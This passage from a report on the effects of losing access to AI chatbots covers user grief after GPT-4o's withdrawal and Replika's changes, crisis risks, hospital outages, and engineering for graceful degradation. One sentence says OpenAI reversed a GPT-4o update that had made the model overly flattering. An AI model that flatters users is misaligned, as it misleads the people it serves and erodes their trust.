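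Neither study shows what share of all ChatGPT users are heavily attached, because the top tenth of the heaviest voice users could be a tiny share of everyone. The rough estimate from Pew's and Verasight's surveys, about 1.6% of US adults, is still a reasonable starting point. Young people may rely on chatbots more. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 13% of American adolescents and young adults, and over 22% of those aged 18 to 21, had used generative AI for mental health advice.

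### The loss of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users liked its warm manner, but in April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model overly flattering.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models users depended on for their work "was a mistake", according to The Guardian. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

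The dispute continued while GPT-4o was still available. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. The company announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* describes organised protests and open letters that accused OpenAI of "calculated deception". HMP Global, which runs events for clinicians, summarised reports of grief and anger among people who had used the model for companionship.

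Several researchers analysed what the protesters wrote. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied X posts from the nine days around the first removal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Yiwen Wu, 2026) used a smaller OpenAI model to sort 61,846 X posts from August 2025 to March 2026 by topic and by the reasons people gave. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared early reactions in Japanese and English. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined complaints on Reddit in the week after GPT-5's release.

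| Study | Posts | Share with an emotional element |
|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 English posts | About 27% expressed attachment |
| *The GPT-4o Shock* | Early posts in two languages | 38.2% in English and 78.4% in Japanese expressed attachment |
| *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* | 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 | At least 30.5% involved emotional engagement |
| Yiwen Wu | 22,879 posts that gave a reason to keep GPT-4o | 36.7% cited trust or the relationship |

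Apart from the Japanese result, the figures are fairly close, even though each study defined attachment differently. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* cites research in which emotional use made up only 1.8% of ChatGPT use. Emotional use accounted for 30.5% of complaints, about 17 times that share. The comparison is rough because people who post on Reddit are not typical users, but it suggests that the people who lost most were a small group who are easy to overlook in usage figures.

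People also protested for reasons other than grief. About 13% of the posts in Lai's study described relying on GPT-4o for work, and many people objected to losing the choice of model. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%). OpenAI might have avoided some of this anger by keeping the old model available for a few months while people tried the new one.

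Only 2.3% of the protesters' posts that Yiwen Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives to the model. Lai suggests that people saw their companion as inseparable from the model. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Many users described the newer models as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint on several generations of GPT models and concluded that they had not become less empathetic. The users may still have noticed a real change, just as a patient can find a new therapist unfamiliar even when the therapist is as kind as the previous one.

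These studies are poor evidence of how common such grief was. Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts, and Yiwen Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that published about ten posts each. People who write under a protest hashtag are already upset, and some exaggerate for an audience. The posts show that some people felt the loss deeply, and why, but the researchers couldn't check anyone's health, so the studies don't show how many became ill.

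### Replika and the closure of companion services

The best evidence on changes to a companion's personality comes from Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could see sexual content. The company removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and chatbots that had flirted the day before replied "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, the company let existing customers return to the earlier version.

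*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the change. Posts containing words linked to mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%). The share of negative posts rose about 12 percentage points more than it had over the same period a year earlier, and stayed high for nearly a month.

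The fivefold increase in mental health posts involved few people. Even if a different person wrote each of the 63 posts, they were under 2% of the 3,784 people in the sample. The word list included phrases such as "I feel alone", which may describe a passing mood. The change could also have drawn distressed people to the forum without making more people distressed. But the count could miss people in such a bad state that they don't post at all.

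In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for ever. On a 100-point scale of mourning, Replika scored 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The researchers recruited them through Replika's online communities, so the sample probably includes many devoted users.

They also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Among those who imagined that an update had made their companion cold, mourning averaged 51 points if they could not undo the update and 39 if they could. Among those who imagined an update that changed nothing, it averaged 8, or 16 if they could undo the update, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change. Letting users undo an update therefore helps, but much less than not changing the companion. Users might react more strongly to a real loss than to an imagined one.

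Replika's users seem to have reacted more strongly than ChatGPT's. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts about the two changes, in which Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion was completely gone. That makes sense, because many people had chosen Replika for a relationship, while most people use ChatGPT for other things.

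When a companion service closes, its users often try to save what they can. In July 2026 the Chinese chatbot Doubao ended a feature that let users build their own agents, giving them 11 days' notice and extra time to save their records. Ling and Zou (2026), in *After the lights go out*, followed 114 accounts on the social network Weibo before and after the closure. Of the 1,719 posts these accounts made during the notice period, 20% concerned saving records, 13% concerned moving the agent's personality elsewhere, and under 2% concerned finding another service that would do the same job. These accounts were unusually active, and people who discuss a backup may not make one, but the pattern suggests a copy of the conversations matters more to such users than a list of rival products.

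When another companion app, Soulmate, closed in 2023, some users held digital funerals and others tried to recreate their companion on a different service. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied five Reddit communities devoted to AI companions and found that about 10% of 500 sampled posts discussed the end or disruption of a relationship with a companion. People who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure than people who had lost it through a company's decision.

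Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that users who believed a change was reversible could get stuck trying to repair their companion. This seems to conflict with the Replika experiment, in which the chance to go back reduced mourning. The likely difference is that participants in the experiment knew they could go back, while many users in the Reddit communities only hoped they could. A company that will not restore a model should probably tell its users so plainly.

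### Where people turn next

Slingshot AI withdrew its well-being app, Ash, from the UK in January 2026 because the rules for such products were unclear. Stamatis and colleagues then surveyed 393 former users, a rare case of researchers asking people what they did after losing support. They asked which source of support people had relied on most since the withdrawal, and the table shows the most common answers.

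| Main source of support after losing Ash | Share |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT | 27.1% |
| None | 26.0% |
| Friends, family or partner | 16.4% |
| Private therapist or counsellor | 8.1% |
| Another well-being app | 5.5% |
| National Health Service | 4.9% |

About 60% reported worse access to support than before. Of those who used general-purpose AI for support, 78% chose it for its instant access and 74% for its low cost, while only 19% found it more helpful than the alternatives. About 16% of the usable written comments expressed distress at losing Ash, and the same share described general-purpose AI as adequate or comparable.

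It is less clear that losing Ash made people feel worse. About 42% reported worse well-being than usual over the past month and 26% reported better, but the survey had no comparison group and no measurements from before the withdrawal. Only 5.3% of the people invited replied, and they had used Ash much more than those who didn't reply. Most of the researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which has an interest in showing that people need its product. Still, the survey gives good reason to doubt that people who lose an AI service will go to a therapist instead.

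### Short outages and clinical harm

There is much less evidence on short outages, when people expect the same chatbot to return. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026), a working paper, studied Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024. Users reacted with frustration, jokes and anxiety, and shared ways of coping. The paper found both emotional attachment and practical reliance, but forum posts can't show how common either was or whether anyone was worse off the next day.

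*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to new models, paraphrases a post by a user who panicked when ChatGPT was down for a few days. When it returned, the user wrote "I missed you," and almost cried when ChatGPT replied that it had missed them too. The ChatGPT outages that OpenAI has explained in detail lasted hours, so the user may have had a problem with their own account or misremembered how long the interruption lasted.

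No study seems to have measured people's mental health before and after a short outage. The evidence from Replika and GPT-4o is a poor substitute, because those users believed they had lost a companion for good. Most people can probably wait out a three-hour outage with no lasting effect, but one at the wrong time could seriously affect a few.

Even when people permanently lose an AI companion, the evidence concerns distress much more than clinical harm, such as a new episode of depression or an injury. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of changed or lost AI companions. Users described sadness, isolation and symptoms of depression, and some compared the loss to a death. But the review concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on a companion as a clinical disorder. It included only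 articles that are free to read, so it may have missed relevant work.

Losing access to an AI system could plausibly cause clinical harm, especially among people who are already unwell, but nobody has shown how often this happens. *Abrupt Termination*, an essay by a clinician, describes a woman who reported that she could not eat or sleep as she was losing GPT-4o. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, cite a study of the therapy chatbot Woebot in which depressive symptoms returned in some users after it ended abruptly. They give no numbers and warn that symptoms can return for other reasons, including an ordinary relapse.

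### Losing access in a crisis

The most dangerous time to lose a chatbot is during a crisis, such as a night when someone is thinking about suicide. Few people will face an outage at such a moment, but it is likely to happen to somebody. ChatGPT's conversations were available 99.95% of the time in the 90 days to late November 2026. At that rate, a person who opens ChatGPT once a night would find it unavailable about once in five and a half years. If four million people did the same, about 2,000 would be unable to use it on an average night. If one in a thousand of those failed attempts came during a crisis, that would be about 730 people a year. The four million and the crisis rate are illustrative, and real failures would cluster on a few bad nights.

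Usage limits create a different risk because they are more likely to interrupt a long conversation than a short one. Someone in distress may write for hours and use up a free allowance that would normally last all day. The provider sets the limit and can see when a user is approaching it, so the interruption is harder to excuse than one caused by an unexpected fault.

A ban can be worse still, because it may last for weeks and come with an accusation of breaking a rule. In 2025, ChatGPT began switching some conversations on sensitive topics, partway through, to models that OpenAI considered better suited to them. This avoids cutting the person off, but the style of the replies could change just when the user most wanted something familiar, and it is unclear whether the switch helped on balance.

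Losing access does not always make a crisis more dangerous. Stamatis and colleagues cite research showing that general-purpose chatbots often fail to recognise a mental health crisis or respond well. If an outage leads someone to call a friend or a crisis line, they may get better help than the chatbot would have given. If they have nobody to call, or feel too ashamed to call anyone, even an imperfect chatbot may have helped by keeping them company until morning. A message with crisis contacts that still appears when the model is down would help in either case.

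### What ending therapy can teach

Therapists treat the end of therapy as part of the treatment. They normally agree on an end date with the client, review what the client has learned and plan how they will manage afterwards. Their ethics codes generally call for them to suggest other help if the client still needs it. Kelly and colleagues cite a study in which clients who had agreed to the ending felt prepared and saw it as natural, while those whose counsellor had forced it felt less ready and more worried.

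Kelly and colleagues apply these ideas to AI support. They classify endings by whether the company planned them and whether users knew about them in advance. The first removal of GPT-4o was planned but abrupt for users, while the model's retirement in 2026 came with 15 days' notice. For planned endings, Kelly and colleagues recommend gradually reducing use, reviewing progress and making a plan for coping. For people at high risk, they suggest a longer transition, an earlier referral and human oversight where possible. These proposals are sensible, but they rest on experience with therapy, and nobody has yet tested whether they reduce harm when a chatbot shuts down.

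The comparison with therapy has limits. A therapist has met the client, accepted responsibility for their care and assessed the risk. Most of OpenAI's users want help with an email or a recipe, and the company might have to read very private conversations to find those at risk. *The GPT-4o Shock* proposes using less intrusive signs, such as sustained daily use, repeated visits after a closure notice and voluntary surveys. These would miss some people and wrongly flag others, but a mistake would do little harm if it led only to a longer notice period or an offer of help.

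A company that sells emotional support has a stronger duty to its users than one that sells a general chatbot some people use for it. Replika advertised its chatbot as a companion that is "always here to listen and talk", so it should have warned users before changing the companion's personality, or explained the change at once if the Italian order left no time for a warning.

### Whether constant access makes dependence worse

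However, constant access may itself deepen dependence. A chatbot is available at any hour and for as long as the user wants to talk, so a lonely person may have less reason to call a friend. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a study of 582 Reddit posts by Replika users, some of whom had come to feel that the chatbot had needs they had to meet. A break might be healthy for those users. OpenAI has cited lower levels of "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5 over GPT-4o, so the company may have had good reason to change part of what the protesters missed.

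The evidence for the objection is mixed. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the heaviest users became more dependent, but the trial can't show that heavy use was the cause. Participants overall ended the month slightly less lonely, but it is hard to know why because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Kelly and colleagues argue that continued access, in at least some form, is better than even a well-planned ending. Poonsiriwong and colleagues would instead build an end date into some companions and have them teach users social skills to use with other people.

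An outage is a poor way to reduce chatbot use, even if some people would be better off using chatbots less. It affects people in crisis as well as people asking for recipes, comes at a time nobody chose, and doesn't teach anyone how to use chatbots less. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night would probably benefit more from a gradual change, such as calling a friend one evening a week and still having the chatbot on the others.

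### Clinics and hospitals

Clinics use AI to draft notes, sort incoming messages and suggest replies to patients. The danger of an interruption depends on which of these jobs stops.

Without the note-writing software, doctors mostly lose time. If each of the six doctors in the clinic described earlier sees 20 patients a day and takes five minutes longer to write a note than to correct a draft, a full day without the software adds ten hours of work across the clinic. A doctor who writes a note late and from memory could also leave out an allergy or a dose, and that could harm the patient weeks later.

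When software that sorts patient messages by urgency fails, the result can be dangerous within hours. Suppose a clinic receives 150 messages overnight. If the sorting fails and one nurse reads the messages in order at two minutes each, the last one waits about five hours. If that message is about chest pain, the delay could be fatal. The clinic could reduce the risk by having several people skim all the messages first, but only if someone notices that the sorting has stopped.

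Hospitals have long experience with computer outages. A typical downtime plan provides printed forms, a recent copy of essential patient information that staff can open without the main system, and people to carry orders to the laboratory and pharmacy. When the system is working again, staff enter the paper records into it. Working on paper is slow, and doctors get no automatic warning when two drugs interact badly, so hospitals usually postpone less urgent care.

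In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to detect disruptions at 759 US hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 separate services. More than half of those services were unrelated to clinical care or impossible to classify. The method could detect that a service had stopped responding but not whether a patient was harmed. The outage shows how one supplier's mistake can affect hundreds of hospitals on the same day, when neighbouring hospitals may be unable to take each other's patients. A failure in a widely used AI model could also disrupt many hospitals at once.

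Cyberattacks usually cause longer interruptions. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when an attack forces hospitals into downtime procedures, they use them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million. According to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, the 2017 WannaCry attack hit 50 British hospitals and led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments.

These figures would exaggerate the effect of most AI outages, which last hours and leave patient records available. But a failure of the records system may be easier to handle in one respect, because everyone can see it and staff switch to a procedure they have practised. A decline in the quality of an AI tool's output will not trigger any such procedure. Doctors may also be out of practice at the task the tool helped with, like those in the colonoscopy study.

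In one reported case, hospitals piloting Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lost access to the model. The effect would be more serious in a hospital that had reorganised its staffing around the model.

During an outage, some patients who use a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor will search the web or call a nurse instead, and may get better advice. Others will wait for the service to return. Waiting an evening rarely matters for a rash, but it can lead to permanent disability if the symptom is sudden weakness on one side of the body, a common sign of a stroke. Anyone with that symptom should call an ambulance whether or not the chatbot is working.

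## Keeping essential functions running when parts fail

Graceful degradation means designing a service so that its most important functions keep running when parts of it fail. Someone first has to decide which functions must keep running, which may slow down and which may stop. Otherwise, all functions compete for the remaining capacity, and a request for a cartoon can delay a question about a drug dose.

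### Deciding what must survive

The ranking depends on who is using the service. For the three users described at the start, it might look like this.

| User | Must survive | May slow down | May stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance developer | The code, a record of what the agents changed, and a way to repair a client's live website | Overnight programming jobs | Experiments and new features |
| Person who talks to a chatbot at night | Crisis contacts and old conversations | New replies | Voice and images |
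| Clinic with six doctors | Allergies, doses, urgent messages and a way to write notes | Draft notes | Routine letters |

The functions in the "must survive" column are fairly cheap to protect because they need only storage, a few fixed pages and people who can still do the work. None of them needs a large AI model.

A provider can't fully determine which functions matter most to each user. Its engineers may see access to old conversations as a convenience they can switch off to reduce the load on a database, but someone who talks to a chatbot at night may need those conversations more than new replies. Users therefore have to protect some essentials themselves, for example by saving a crisis number in their phone.

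An essential function should depend on as few other systems as possible. During the Claude outage of 29 September 2026, many people couldn't sign in, although existing conversations mostly worked. If a list of crisis contacts had appeared only after login, those people couldn't have seen it. An app can store such a list on the phone so that people can open it without logging in or being online.

### Retries and circuit breakers

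The simplest response to a failed request is to send it again, and software normally does this after a timeout or a temporary server error. Retrying works well for a brief fault but badly when many programs retry at the same moment. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which 100 agents hit a momentary server error and all retried at the same fixed interval. Each wave of retries used up the provider's request limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently.

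The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failure and to add a random delay, so that the programs stop retrying in step. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, used the rule

wait in seconds = min(30, 2^a + r),

where a is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on, and r is a random number between 0 and 1. The waits are one to two seconds, then two to three, then four to five, up to a maximum of 30. From the sixth retry on, every wait is exactly 30 seconds and the new randomness disappears, so it would be safer to randomise the whole wait.

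Longer waits between retries spread the requests out but don't add capacity. In one of Pandey and Singh's tests, the backup provider accepted only 15 requests a minute. At that rate, a hundred conversations would have needed almost seven minutes to get through, however the software timed its retries.

Retrying also doesn't help when the fault is permanent. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe software that kept retrying after a tool returned a badly formed answer, running up $2,400 in API charges over a weekend. A retry can do harm if the original request succeeded and only the confirmation was lost. An agent might email a client twice, for example. To prevent this, the software can give each action a unique number so that the receiving system ignores duplicates.

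A circuit breaker stops calls to a part that keeps failing. Paul and Nandy set theirs to trip after five failures in 30 seconds. For the next 30 seconds, the rest of the system got a prepared fallback response immediately instead of waiting for a timeout. They tested it by introducing 23 kinds of fault, 100 times each, into a system of six components, including a document search, a model and a set of tools. A fault reached 3.8 components on average without the breaker and 0.4 with it.

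The exact figures come from one test system with small, older models and may not hold elsewhere. Paul and Nandy also found that systems with at least three of their protections recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. They acknowledge that many companies already use delayed retries, so the gain over normal practice is probably smaller.

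A circuit breaker that trips too easily cuts off a healthy service because of a few failed requests. It can also cause problems when it closes and lets requests through again, if all the delayed work arrives at once. That happened at OpenAI in March 2026, when queued changes took many inference engines out of service. It is safer to let a few test requests through first and restore the rest gradually.

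A breaker that counts only errors will miss bad answers. Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents from open-source projects and companies, and in about half of them the system produced wrong output while passing every health check. These silent faults took 4.2 days to detect on average, while crashes took 12 minutes. In the tests, automatic quality checks between components caught 73% of silent faults and typically added 0.12 seconds to a request. That delay is negligible for a clinic note but may be noticeable in a voice conversation.

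### Queues, and who loses access first

A service can queue requests when they arrive faster than it can answer them. This works for the clinic's draft notes, which can usually wait until lunchtime, but not for a conversation.

A queue can absorb a short burst of requests but can't fix a lasting shortage of capacity. If 110 requests arrive each minute and the servers can handle 100, then after an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front. By then some users will have given up or asked again, and the servers will be generating answers that nobody reads. A queue needs a maximum length, and old requests need to expire. Ranganathan and colleagues describe an overload at Microsoft in which engineers limited the number of waiting requests and slowed down individual customers who sent too many. They report that availability stabilised and the system turned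 away fewer requests, but they give no figures for this case.

Once the queue is full, the service has to refuse some requests so that others succeed, which engineers call load shedding. Operators can choose which requests to refuse by subscription plan. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 17 November 2026* (2026) records an update from OpenAI the next day about increased conversation errors "for Free and Go users" (Go is a low-cost plan). IsAIDownNow listed ChatGPT as normal again about five hours after the update.

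A customer's plan can affect how reliable a service is, according to the standing notice on OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025). This isn't evidence that OpenAI deliberately cut off the affected users. Different plans may use different models or servers, and a fault in one group of servers would affect only the plans that use it. Ranganathan and colleagues report that engineers at Microsoft gave some high-priority customers their own endpoints so that other people's traffic could not crowd them out.

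When a provider short on capacity cuts off free users first, the loss tends to fall on people with the fewest substitutes. People on free plans are probably less likely to have a second subscription, and some of those who ask a chatbot about their health can't afford a doctor. There is still a reasonable case for serving paying customers first, because they fund the service and some have contracts that promise a certain availability.

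A provider short of computing capacity would often do better to limit service by function. If an agent's long programming job uses as much computing as 1,000 short text replies, postponing it lets 1,000 people get an answer. The provider could pause video generation first, then delay long jobs, and keep a small reserve for short text messages on every plan. Paul and Nandy's tests give some support for reserves. When each component had its own share of memory, connections and requests, a fault affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78%, though peak memory use was 18% higher.

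Reserving capacity for short messages is harder to abuse than giving priority to messages that sound distressed, because each short message uses so little computing. Prioritizing distress is more tempting, but people would soon learn to add expressions of despair to routine requests.

Software that limits requests can itself cause an outage. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh describe a bug in LiteLLM, a program that connects other software to many AI providers. To limit how many requests ran at once, LiteLLM added one to a counter when a request began and subtracted one when it ended. Some failed requests never triggered the subtraction. After enough failures, the counter reached its limit and LiteLLM refused every new request, even though none were running. Making the counts expire after a few minutes prevents this.

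### Saved history, checkpoints and local models

If the model is down, a service can still let people read their old conversations. This fails when the history is in the same database as everything else, as in March 2026, when a slow database made all of Claude.ai slow or unavailable. A copy on the user's device would still be available, but anyone who can unlock the device may be able to read it. That is a serious drawback for someone who shares a computer with the person they have been writing about.

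A checkpoint saves an agent's progress so the agent can resume after an interruption instead of starting again. Software can save one at regular intervals and before any step that is hard to reverse. With a checkpoint every 15 minutes, the freelance developer would lose, on average, seven or eight minutes of work per agent in an outage, instead of half the night.

Checkpoints work less well when the agent acts on the outside world. Suppose it saves its progress, changes a client's database and then loses its connection. When it resumes from the checkpoint, it may make the same change again. The agent should therefore record each action before and after carrying it out. When it restarts, it should check whether the last action took effect. If another provider's model takes over, it also needs the plan in plain language, because it may not understand the first model's abbreviated notes.

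An open-weight model on the user's own device protects against outages and bans as well as withdrawals. Notebookcheck points out that some models now fit on an iPhone, and that Meta offers one for computers with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. It considers them weaker than large cloud models but more useful in an outage than a second subscription, though this seems to underrate second subscriptions. The user has to download the model beforehand, and a phone may run short of memory or battery during a long conversation.

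### What a second provider adds

Suppose two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once 0.0025% of the time (0.005 × 0.005), or about 13 minutes a year on average.

That figure is very sensitive to shared causes. Let q be the share of time that each provider is down and s the share of its downtime that has a cause in common with the other's. Then, approximately,

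hours when both are down = 8,760 × [s × q + ((1 − s) × q)²].

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap.

| Share of downtime with a shared cause | Both down in a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 25% | 11.1 hours |

If the two providers share a tenth of their downtime, the user has no service for about 21 times as long as the simple calculation suggests. The total is then 4.6 hours, still almost 90% less than the 44 hours with one provider, so a second provider is well worth having for important work. But it is not enough for a function that can never go a whole afternoon without a substitute.

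The real shared part is hard to estimate. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (SpaceXAI's chatbot) all had outages. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) called it unusual for all three to fail at once. According to Notebookcheck's times, the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped for 78 minutes, six times the yearly overlap in the example with independent failures. Google's Gemini had no official outage that day.

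OpenAI later blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI reported an outage at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to companies that rent computing power from it. None of this establishes a common cause. Some news outlets blamed a Microsoft data centre region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's public incident history.

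Outages can also overlap by chance. Wu's archive records 887 hours of disruption at OpenAI and 838 at Anthropic in a period of 16,000 hours. If these disruptions were independent, they would overlap for about 46 hours (887 × 838 ÷ 16,000), or roughly two hours a month. With xAI's 234 hours included, all three companies' disruptions would overlap for only about 41 minutes in 22 months. The September outage is therefore weak evidence of a link between OpenAI and Anthropic and somewhat better evidence of a link among all three, but it is a single event.

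Older data are just as inconclusive. Chu and colleagues saw no clear link between companies' failures and suggested using one provider as a backup for another. By their count, ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with about 11% of all days. For the two companies' APIs, the overlap was lower than normal, at one day out of 25 (4%) instead of 7%. These numbers are too small to show whether the companies share 10% of their failures, and outages on the same day may have happened at different hours.

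Better data would include exact start and end times for each model and region, measured in the same way for both providers. Wu's archive is public, so anyone can already use it to count overlapping hours. But timing alone can't show whether failures are linked, because both companies' failures are more common during working hours in California, so even unrelated ones will overlap more often than the simple calculation predicts. Researchers would also need the cause of each failure, including the supplier and the data centre region, which status reports rarely give.

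They would also need traffic figures, because one provider's outage can overload another, and a list of shared suppliers would not show that connection. If a provider has five times as many users as its rival and a tenth of them switch during an outage, the rival's load rises by half.

A single customer would need years of records, or data pooled from many customers, to tell whether the shared part is 5% or 15%. If a typical outage lasts just under three hours, 44 hours of downtime a year is about 16 outages, and a tenth of those is one or two.

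### Switching in the middle of a conversation

When software switches to another provider, the new model has no record of the conversation except what the software sends it. *ContinuityBench* measured how much this matters. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that sells software for switching providers, wrote 150 short conversations. In each, the user mentioned a fact, such as a favourite cuisine, chatted about other things and then asked what the fact was. The researchers then simulated a failure at OpenAI and sent the request to an Anthropic model. They ran all 150 conversations five times.

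The new model gave the right answer in 744 of 750 cases (99.2%) when the software forwarded the full conversation, and in none when it forwarded only the last message. The zero was inevitable, since no model could know the user's favourite cuisine without seeing the earlier messages. The test is still useful because a monitor that checks only whether an answer arrived would not detect that the earlier messages were missing.

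Forwarding the whole conversation instead of only the last message added 0.06 seconds to the reply time on average. In one case in 20, though, the reply took at least 13.6 seconds longer, probably in part because response times already varied widely. A caller might hang up on a voice assistant during a delay that long.

The 99.2% is a good result for remembering one fact across at most 11 messages. It doesn't show that a new model could continue from a year of nightly conversations with the old one, or give equally good advice. Switching between copies of the same model avoids that problem, and Ranganathan and colleagues report that more requests succeeded after one such switch at Microsoft.

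Forwarding the history also shares patients' words with a second company. The clinic's vendor therefore needs a suitable agreement with the backup provider in advance, and the clinic should know who that provider is.

### The danger of a silent substitute

A fallback model keeps the service available, but it can make the answers worse without anyone noticing. The clinic's doctors write about 120 notes a day. Suppose the usual model gets a dose wrong in one note out of 200, the fallback in one out of 40, and the doctors catch 90% of these errors. An uncaught error would occur about every three days instead of every 17. The doctors may also catch fewer errors than usual, because after months of nearly perfect drafts they are used to reading quickly.

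The vendor should therefore label every draft that comes from the fallback, so that doctors know to check it more carefully. It should also test the fallback on the same past consultations it used to test the main model. If the fallback fails that test, the clinic is better off typing, which is slow but which its doctors know how to do.

The person who talks to a chatbot at night has fewer alternatives, so a weaker fallback model may be better than an error message. It would have to be safe in a crisis, though, and a model that writes pleasant small talk may still miss a hint about suicide. The provider should test the fallback on such conversations before relying on it. The provider can also show crisis contacts in every conversation the fallback handles, rather than rely on software to detect who is in danger. Some people will find the contacts irritating and others will stop noticing them,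 so a single line below the reply is probably better than a message that interrupts the conversation.

A companion's manner will also change when another model takes over, as it did for GPT-4o's users. A service can tell users that their usual model is unavailable and let them choose whether to wait or talk to another one. Users should find the change easier to accept if they know it is temporary than if they think their companion has turned cold.

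Switching to a backup provider can remove safety checks, because the main provider may screen requests automatically while the backup expects customers to do their own screening. The checks can also fail while the model still works, as OpenAI's Moderation API did in 2025, so engineers have to decide beforehand how the service will respond. Refusing to answer makes sense for image generation, where a delay does little harm and the output could be illegal. For someone in distress, a refusal could be dangerous, so the service should show a fixed page with crisis contacts instead.

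### Graduated restrictions on accounts

The milder alternatives to a ban described earlier rely on the same kind of ranking, keeping an account's safer functions open. Each alternative gives a real abuser some opportunity to misuse the account, so each needs a limit.

| Step | How an abuser could exploit it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block the risky feature first | Work out what triggered the block and use another feature | Suspend the account if the abuse continues elsewhere |
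| Keep data export open | Download the owner's conversations from a stolen account | Check the user's identity again before the export |
| Keep billing open | Send a refund to a different card | Allow cancellation, but refund only the original card |
| Let running work finish | Complete an attack that is already under way | Exclude the flagged work, and limit time and spending |
| Set a deadline for human review | Flood the reviewers with appeals until it passes | Restore only low-risk features if it does |

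Letting suspended users export their data is less risky than it may seem. Someone using a model's answers to copy it has normally saved them already, so blocking export hardly slows them down. But without export, a legitimate user who never made a backup could lose years of notes.

Letting work finish matters most with agents. If the provider cuts off one of the freelance developer's agents halfway through a database change, the client's website may stop working. The provider could instead let the agent reach its next checkpoint before stopping it. But the provider has to stop an agent suspected of an attack immediately, because two more minutes may be enough to steal a password.

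A review deadline prevents a temporary suspension from becoming permanent through neglect, but it has to work even when abusers deliberately flood the provider with appeals. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If its staff could review 3,000 a day and abusers sent an extra 10,000, the backlog would grow by 9,200 a day. A rule that fully restored every unreviewed account after 48 hours would let most of the abusers back in. Restoring only access to history, data export and perhaps a small allowance of text replies would give them very little. The provider could also review appeals from long-standing customers first.

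Every suspension notice should include crisis contacts, since the provider can't know whether the user was about to write about a crisis. Listing these contacts doesn't help anyone misuse the service. The main risk is an outdated number or one for the wrong country, so the provider has to check the list regularly. The contacts should appear on the screen that blocks the login as well as in an email, which the user may not read until morning.

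### Rehearsing failures

Using a fallback before an emergency is the only reliable way to find out whether it works. Engineers can switch off a component for a small share of users at a quiet time, while someone stands ready to switch it back on. Ideally they also test what happens when a component slows down or returns wrong answers, since these failures are harder to notice than a complete one.

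Testing a fallback with too little traffic can give false confidence. In an early version of Pandey and Singh's system, switching providers worked almost perfectly with five conversations at once. With 100 conversations, the new model had the right context only about 28% of the time, yet the system reported every request as successful. The conversations shared one area of memory, so parts of one user's conversation ended up in another's. In a real service, this would have been a privacy breach as well as a failed fallback.

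The freelance developer can test the backup in one evening by disabling the main provider's API key while the agents are working. If the jobs don't resume with the second provider, the developer will learn what is missing, perhaps a password or instructions stored only in the main account. The provider of a companion chatbot should check that its crisis page still loads when the login, the model and the main database are all switched off.

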